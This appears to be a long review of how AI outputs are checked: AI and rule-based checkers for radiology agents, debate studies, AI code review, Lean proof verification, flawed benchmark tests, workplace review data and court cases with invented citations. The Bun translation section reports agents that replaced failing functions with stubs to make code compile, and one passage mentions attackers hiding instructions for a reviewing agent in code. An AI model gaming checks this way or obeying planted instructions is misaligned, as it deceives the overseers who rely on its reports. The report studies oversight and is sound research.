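A program that applies fixed rules doesn't share a language model's biases. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based checks with checks by a language model. Six AI agents read invented patient records and recorded details such as whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. Nearly half of the cases included a misleading document, such as a letter from another hospital that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

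Each agent worked through every case under three conditions. In the first, the system checked only basics such as permissions and patient identity. The second added 11 rules, such as that a cited report must exist and be current. The third kept those rules and added a language model that compared each entry with the patient's documents. If the checks blocked an entry, the agent could revise it.

| Checks before an entry | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Blocked unnecessarily |
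|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 | |
| Rules added | 16.7% | 196 | 125 (64%) |
| Rules and a language model added | 13.2% | 595 | 404 (68%) |

The two checks together prevented about a third of the serious errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the further reduction from the language model is less likely to be. Each condition had 546 runs, so by a rough calculation the checks blocked 12 harmless actions for every run in which they prevented a serious error. The agents could usually revise their entries without human help, and they completed no fewer tasks correctly. If a radiologist had to resolve each block, the false alarms would be a much greater burden.

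Eminovic and colleagues also replaced the checking model with a larger one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents, but this did not reduce errors further. In cases with a misleading document, 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited that document as their source, so the agents had usually read it and relied on it. The checking model saw the same documents. Two reviewers can therefore make the same mistake because they rely on the same misleading document, even if they were trained entirely differently. If that document is a letter from another hospital, calling the hospital would be more useful than having a third model read the letter.

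### Critiques and debates that help a person decide

An AI reviewer can also supply objections or arguments and leave the verdict to a human. The person may then give less attention to problems the AI doesn't mention. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews increased the number of minor problems the developers found, but not the number of serious ones. They didn't save the developers time or make them more confident. The 82.1% for humans and agents together rests on the assumption that people still find everything they would have found alone, which this study gives some reason to doubt.

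Debate gives the judge two opposing arguments instead of one review. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on people without expertise in ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again.

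After the debate, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would be right half of the time, however, and more than four in ten participants still chose the false statement. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one of the statements, true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. This fits the results with lay readers, who accepted more wrong answers when they saw a one-sided argument for them. Groups of judges whose votes the researchers weighted had the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

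When AI models judged the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall may be due to chance. These models already knew much more about the topics than the human participants, so they had less room to improve and more right answers to abandon.

In earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues summarise, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently work better than having the judges answer directly. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many human errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent has an incentive to bring up. Debate's advantage over a single adviser is also partly due to the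 design of the test, since researchers typically assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

### Should agents replace human inspection?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should take over the review of most code changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and programmers often wait more than a day for a response. When AI writes the code, the review queue grows and human approval becomes a formality. Monperrus claims that agents can already serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must be accountable.

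His paper presents no new data, but later results support part of it. A ten-minute review almost eliminates the wait before a merge, and the best agent found 64.2% of the known bugs that human reviewers had let through. Reviewers who don't use agents would therefore miss many bugs that agents can find with little effort.

The case for leaving humans out is weaker. The same agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that humans had caught, and agents did worse on large changes and private code. Human reviewers were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. Yang, He and colleagues conclude that agents should work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little damage. Monperrus's exceptions bring him fairly close to this position, and they disagree mostly about how many ordinary changes are safe enough to skip human review. Neither benchmark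 can settle that, because neither compares defects in projects that dropped human review with defects in projects that kept it.

Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to produce, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through. In SecPRBench, the best of the eight agents caught 78.1% of the flaws, and a rule letting any one of the eight block a change would have caught 91.3%.

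Applied literally, the rule requiring unanimous approval would also have blocked at least 97.4% of the fixed versions, because GLM 5.3 alone reported something on that share. The instructions encouraged agents to report anything plausible, and some of those findings may have been real. A team could block changes only for severe findings, but it would then need to know how often agents rate a real flaw as minor. Someone would also still have to decide which severe findings were true.

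## Audits of proofs and software tests: what an automatic check establishes

A program that checks proofs or runs tests can settle some questions that AI reviewers leave open. It applies fixed rules, gives the same verdict every time, and isn't affected by how convincing an output sounds. But it can only compare the output with a specification, which someone has to get right.

### How a proof assistant checks a theorem

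A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. One rule allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

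A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the proof's author or even understand the proof. An AI system can look for a proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel will reject a faulty attempt. The reader still has to check that the author added no extra assumptions and left no gaps. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets an author skip part of a proof temporarily, and Lean warns the reader wherever a proof relies on it. The reader also has to check that the theorem states the intended claim, which the kernel can't do.

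Take twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Mathematicians have long tried to prove that there are infinitely many. A correct formal statement would be:

**For every n there is a p such that p > n and both p and p + 2 are prime.**

Suppose that someone writes "if" instead of "and" by mistake:

**For every n there is a p such that if p > n, then both p and p + 2 are prime.**

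This takes one line to prove. Choosing p = n makes p > n false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would correctly accept the proof because the theorem is true, but the theorem does not establish anything about twin primes. Experimenting with the statement would reveal the mistake, while rereading the proof would not. If the reader replaces "prime" with "both even and odd", which no number is, the same proof still works.

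### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from a test in which the model received about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is providing Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results do not have one. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

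The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit.

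Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. Experts may take a long time to find the errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

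Without a formal proof, even the company that produced a result may misjudge whether it is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt that the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

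Formalising a proof can take far more work than writing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise in Lean. Most of that length came from a deep theorem that the proof relied on and that nobody had yet put into Lean.

### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A proof assistant will catch a sign error in a written argument only if the formal proof follows that argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the two can differ. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors,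 (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof established the theorem without exposing the error in the written argument.

They found differences of this kind in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker and does not prove the paper's estimate.

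Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Whether the mismatch matters depends on which part of the work someone uses. A mathematician can safely cite the main theorem if its formal statement is right. But a mathematician who uses the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives in another proof can't rely on the Lean check as evidence that the estimate is true.

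Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem. Their claim is about all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one paper with its Lean version, although this takes up some of the time that Lean was supposed to save. Mathematicians can't make that comparison for OpenAI's latest claim, which is about the theory physicists use to describe forces between particles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

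### Tests that reject correct work

Most software has no formal proof, and programmers rely on tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass shows only that the program did what the tester expected on that input.

A test can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct program, for example because it requires an exact wording that nobody asked for. It can also miss an error by passing a faulty program because it never triggers the fault. Human reviewers can make both kinds of mistake.

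Audits of benchmarks have found many tests of the first kind. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. An AI system has to change the code to solve each problem, and hidden tests then grade the change. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. This rate is a poor estimate for the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to have faulty tests.

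OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this human review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

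Some tests required details that the instructions left out or contradicted. These faults mostly cause reasonable work to be rejected. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

The real share of tests that let bad work pass may be higher. When a test rejects a good solution, an auditor can investigate the failure, but a bad solution that passes looks like any other success. OpenAI's filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, and the engineers reviewed only the tasks it flagged.

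The scores on SWE-bench Pro also show that models pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed. A model may have passed those with incomplete work, by guessing an unstated requirement, or because it had seen the original code in training.

Answer keys can be wrong too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A mistake in an answer key can lead a check to reject the right answer and accept a wrong one that contains the same mistake.

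### Tests that pass work a project would refuse

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the second kind of failure in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, took part from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 265 AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, without knowing who had written each change.

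The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in judgement. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Some of those changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions, so the tests passed faulty work less often than the headline result suggests. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

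METR also gave the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, from 27 problems. The maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of the 27. This result and OpenAI's 59.4% can both be right because the two audits measured different things. OpenAI checked whether a problem's tests rejected correct solutions, and looked only at problems that models often failed. METR checked whether particular failed changes were good enough to accept, and a change can be wrong even if the tests are also too strict.

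For a team about to release software, a test that is too strict wastes a programmer's time, but one that is too weak lets faults reach users.

### Translating a program too long to read

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he checked an AI translation too long for anyone to read in full. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had made Bun crash. About 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on the translation at a time. After 11 days Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He has an interest in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

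The most useful check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system alone, they compared actual and expected results about 1.39 million times. He merged the translation only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The Rust compiler provided another check, and at one stage it reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.

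At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the changed lines but none of the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the program would free the same memory twice, although the compiler had accepted the code. Reviewers based on the same model may share the author's errors, but the tests and the compiler did not depend on that model.

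Agents sometimes passed a check without doing the work. When told to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs, placeholders that do nothing useful, and added long comments to explain their workarounds. Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. When something went wrong, he generally changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also read much of the new code beside the old and checked that the reviewers were catching the differences.

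Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults. One came from a line that added a file to a list inside an "assert", a check meant to detect programming mistakes. In Zig, the code inside the check runs in every version of the program. Its Rust replacement runs only in the debugging version, so the version for users never added the file. The two lines look almost the same, and the debugging version worked. Another fault was a temporary value left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

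Sumner reports that his team has fixed all 19. The team has since run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and other structured text, 100 billion times on automatically generated input, which has led to about 15 more proposed fixes. Some of these may be for faults that predate the translation.

After the code was merged, there was still time to find faults before the official version brought it to all of Bun's users. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had included the translation since 17 June, so the harm deadline came earlier for its users. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the unreleased Bun version's number in his own copy of Claude Code.

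Few teams could copy this method for a new program. Sumner had an old version to compare with and a large set of tests that people had built up over years. A team that asks an AI system to write something new has no old version, and if the system also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the program and the tests.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want to go beyond tests and prove that AI systems themselves are safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) discusses one such proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within that model.

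A proof is attractive mainly because it covers every case the model describes, which tests can rarely do. As with Lean, nobody would have to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was an AI system.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests software on automatically generated inputs. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks its advocates promise too much. Even a small language model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof that treated a computer's rounded numbers as exact would not apply to the real system. He also doubts that developers could avoid these problems by using formally verified software instead of general AI, because he expects such software to do worse at the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

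His more general objection is that a proof shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would prefer researchers to spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does, so nobody could write the specification.

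The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with the hospital's limit on single doses of concentrated saline. Programmers could prove that an ordering system never exceeds the limit, but they would have to assume that the ward's stock is labeled with the correct concentration and that each order goes to the right patient.

Hatfield-Dodds gave his talk in October 2024, before AI systems were producing hundreds of Lean proofs. The labour of writing proofs is now a weaker objection, at least for ordinary software, but his point about specifications still applies, as the mistaken twin-prime theorem shows.

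Checking a rule instead of each output can still be worthwhile if people can tell whether the rule is right. A maximum dose fits on one line, and a pharmacist can judge whether it is correct. Nobody can yet judge a rule that separates safe DNA from dangerous DNA, and a machine that proved every sequence met a mistaken rule would still make the dangerous sequences the rule allowed.

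## Workplace records and surveys: how much AI output is checked

A reviewer can catch an error only in an output they look at. The experiments made sure that participants judged the cases they were given. At work, outputs arrive whether or not anyone has time to check them, and AI systems have greatly increased their number. The most detailed records of how people cope again come from software development.

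### When the number of outputs doubles

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for checking and receives 48 items a day, or 7.5 minutes per item. If the number of items doubles to 96, the reviewer can either cut the time to 3.75 minutes per item or keep to 7.5 minutes and leave 48 items unchecked every day. In the second case, the backlog reaches 240 items after five days, and a new item waits five working days to be checked. If an output can cause harm within two days, a reviewer who checks items in order of arrival will reach it too late from the third day on.

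The reviewer could also approve half of the items unread. If a full review catches 75% of errors, reviewing a random half of the items catches 37.5% of them. Hurrying through all 96 items would be better only if it caught more than 37.5%. A reviewer who can tell which items are risky could review only those. If the riskier half contains 80% of the errors, reviewing that half catches 60% of all errors.

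Six hours a day is also a high estimate of review time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. Eight hours, the middle of that range, is enough to review 64 items a week at 7.5 minutes each, or about 13 per working day.

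### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged code changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Its main results cover the 564 who were active for at least three months. On average, each active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

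To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 changes a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the researchers attribute the 6 extra changes to AI, a gain of 25% over 24.

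The main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with people who had not yet started using AI, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and either result could be due to chance. The size of AI's contribution is therefore uncertain, but reviewers had to handle the extra changes whatever their cause.

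The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes. This is the shortage of checking time that Catalini and colleagues' economic model predicts. The next table combines the growth in volume with the review rates that He and colleagues report. For every 100 changes in the earlier period there were about 310 at the end:

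| | Share before | Share at the end | Number before, of 100 | Number at the end, of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The last two columns are approximate because they rely on the earlier shares applying to early 2025. They show that people commented on more changes than before, even though the share they commented on fell by almost half. But about nine times as many changes went without any human review.

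Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether a reviewer spent half an hour reading a change carefully before approving it or didn't read it at all.

Queues also grew. Before the rise in volume, nine in ten of the changes that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more changes were skipping the slow queue, not because the company had solved the problem. Late in the period, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

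Reviewers didn't treat AI-written changes more leniently than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the rest to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. By the end of the period, about 90% of changes had the label, so the fall in human review affected the company's code as a whole.

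### What the number of reverts can show

More defects may have got through. He and colleagues describe the share of changes that the company merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. That share is a poor measure of quality, since a company that approves changes automatically will merge most of them, whether good or bad.

Reverts are more informative. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes at the end than before, and developers who started using AI did not produce a larger share of them. For this to prove that no more defects were getting through, people would have to notice and undo a constant share of them:

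**revert rate = share of merged changes with a defect × share of those that someone notices × share of the noticed ones that people undo**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a serious defect. Developers notice six, revert three of those and repair the other three with a further change. Later, 20 of every 1,000 contain a serious defect, but fewer people have read the code, so developers still notice only six and revert three. The revert rate is 0.3% both times, although unnoticed defects have risen from 4 to 14 per 1,000 changes.

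Growth in volume also lowers the revert rate, because if a defect takes a month to discover, the revert counts against the next month's larger total. Some defects, such as code that works but is hard to maintain, never lead to a revert.

A sudden, large increase in badly broken changes would probably have led to more reverts, so the company's records are reasonable evidence that there wasn't one. They are much weaker evidence about subtle faults, the kind a hurried reviewer is most likely to miss.

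Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while changes overall grew 1.8 times, measured the same way. That could mean that AI-written code had more bugs, or that developers were finally clearing up old ones. After merging an AI-written change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week. But they were also about five points more likely to submit a new feature there, so they may have been busier.

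### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects keep public records, so researchers can compare many of them. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI software. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

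About 80% of changes without traceable AI use met this standard, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traceable AI use was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. The researchers could recognise AI use only from traces such as a coding tool's signature, which they found in about 17% of changes by mid-2026. Many changes in the comparison group probably involved AI too, so the true difference between code written with and without AI could be larger or smaller.

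The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes. For June 2026, this gave review rates of 78.1% with traceable AI use and 78.2% without it. This can happen when a few projects merge many AI-assisted changes and review a relatively small share of them. Suppose one project has 10 contributors and reviews 68% of its 900 AI-assisted changes, while another has 90 contributors and reviews 80% of its 100. The rate across all 1,000 changes is 69%, but weighting by contributors raises it to 79% because the result then mostly reflects the project where most contributors work.

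Review was much rarer for the 42 most prolific accounts, which had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, fewer than 30% from February 2026 on, and 20% in June. Bodkin and colleagues call the accounts "fleet operators", but selected them by volume alone and did not establish how much they used AI. Some may belong to people who run many AI agents, and others may run older kinds of automation. Part of the fall comes from changes in which projects the data cover. Among projects active in every quarter of the study, the review rate was typically about 40%. Still, these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

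Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code they approved. The number fell from about four in early 2024 to 1.8 by June 2026 for changes without traceable AI use and 1.4 for AI-assisted ones. Reviewers may have read less carefully, but wordier code or automatic checks that had already dealt with small faults could also explain the drop. The review rate stayed near 80% throughout, so that figure alone would not have shown the decline.

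*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of changes written by AI agents became more common in open-source projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual level for human-written changes. Developers may have trusted agents too readily at first and then learned to check them.

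The trend depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had told the agent to do it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. The distinction matters for catching errors because a developer who misunderstood the task when instructing the agent may well overlook the same misunderstanding in the result.

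### What reviewers say about their own work

Surveys can cover things that leave no record, such as whether a reviewer felt rushed. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads, one of whom said of impatient colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". They then received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they had wanted to. When asked about the change since before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% said less often. 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

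Only 9% of the developers contacted responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The company also encourages AI use and gives its developers ample access to the tools, so the figures may not apply to firms that have adopted AI more slowly.

Most of the respondents already used AI to help with reviews, and 78% of those asked said it had made their reviews better. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than others did, most likely because developers with long queues turn to AI for help. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, which is consistent with the tests in which AI reviewers overlooked many known bugs. And 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

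Someone who uses AI to write a code change can save hours, but the reviewer then has to establish that it is correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Besides reading the code, they often had to work out why the author wanted the change, whether anyone had tried it and who would maintain it later.

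Many respondents try to hand this work back to the person who submitted the change. Before they review an AI-written change, 66.5% want it to pass its automatic tests, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain it. A vague AI-generated description makes 64.9% of respondents more likely to postpone or skip the review. Only 19.2% said they apply the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change.

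Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey also most often called it helpful to expect authors to check their own changes before submitting them, among the ways of easing the reviewing load that did not depend on an AI reviewer. This reduces reviewers' work only if authors do the check themselves instead of leaving it to the AI system that wrote the change.

Rahman and colleagues also asked whether respondents would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. For a change that reorganises code without altering what it does, 52.3% would probably accept it from a person and 19.7% from an AI system. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. The researchers regard these gaps as upper bounds, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation.

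### Reported checking and observed checking

Outside software, most evidence about everyday checking comes from asking people. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and about 75% of those they asked said they check AI output at least sometimes. That figure does not show how much output people check. If three quarters of users check one answer in five and the rest never check, users check 15% of all answers. If those three quarters check four in five, the total is 60%. In either case, they could truthfully say "at least sometimes". Respondents may also mean different things by checking, from opening a source to asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

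Researchers may see less checking when they watch people instead of asking them. In the experiment mentioned earlier, users of an AI search tool rarely clicked on its sources. Practitioners told Rahman and colleagues that they had demanding standards for AI-written code, but at the company that doubled its output, people left written comments on only 21% of changes. These were different people, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, and a reviewer with strict standards can apply them only to the few changes there is time for.

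Records can also miss checks, because a developer who reads an agent's work carefully before submitting it may leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. In their invented example, someone has reviewed every change to a program that ranks experiments, but the auditors find that nobody on the team knew the program could give a high rank to an experiment that had stopped early. If a quarter of a laboratory's work would fail such an audit, 17 audits of randomly chosen work would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The researchers have not yet tried the method in a real laboratory.

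Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, including those that every reviewer accepted, and even a perfect record of who read what would not show that. In the physician trials, researchers knew which outputs were wrong because they had planted the errors. A company could estimate its catch rate by having a second person carefully recheck a random sample of the outputs its reviewers accepted.

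Suppose reviewers have flagged 30 real errors and accepted 922 outputs, and a recheck of 100 accepted outputs finds one more error. The reviewers then probably missed about nine errors in total and caught 77% of all errors. This estimate is very rough, since finding three errors in the same sample would have put it at 52%, and finding none would have put it at 100%. It would also be too high if the person doing the recheck missed the same errors as the reviewers.

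## Incident reports: who found the error, and how late

An incident report describes an error that someone has already found, usually after it passed whatever review took place. The report can show who found the error, what revealed it and whether there was still time to prevent harm. Many of the best-documented examples come from courts, because judges often explain in public decisions what went wrong.

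### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model asked for such decisions may invent some, with a plausible name, court and date. Anyone with access to a legal database can check within minutes whether a decision exists.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline in New York, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief on 1 March 2023 that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented. On 15 March the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. The judge had not yet ruled on the airline's request to dismiss the lawsuit, so the court could still keep the invented cases from affecting the ruling. But the passenger's lawyers did not admit the problem at once, and the court did not resolve the matter until 22 June, when it imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to a summary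 by Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

Opposing lawyers are well placed to catch false citations. They have a legal database, and they usually get to reply before the judge rules. They also gain by exposing an error, as Bob does in the debate about primes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes find them.

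Catching fabricated citations in one filing doesn't prevent more in the next. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defence called them citation or formatting errors and cited more invented cases in its next filing. In its reply brief, it admitted "a serious error" but added still more. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

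A person can also find the error in time but fail to report or correct it. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who noticed the problem in his filing before the hearing but did not alert the court. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the invented cases were removed from a filing, but the statements of law they had been cited to support stayed in. The court found in December 2025 that this did not correct the error.

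There is less time to catch fabricated material when it is in a judge's own order, because the order can take effect as soon as the court issues it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order against Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, misquoted the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. Suspicions arose only after the court had issued the order. The judge called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected his legal reasoning. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed, overturned a later order in the same case and gave the case to another judge.

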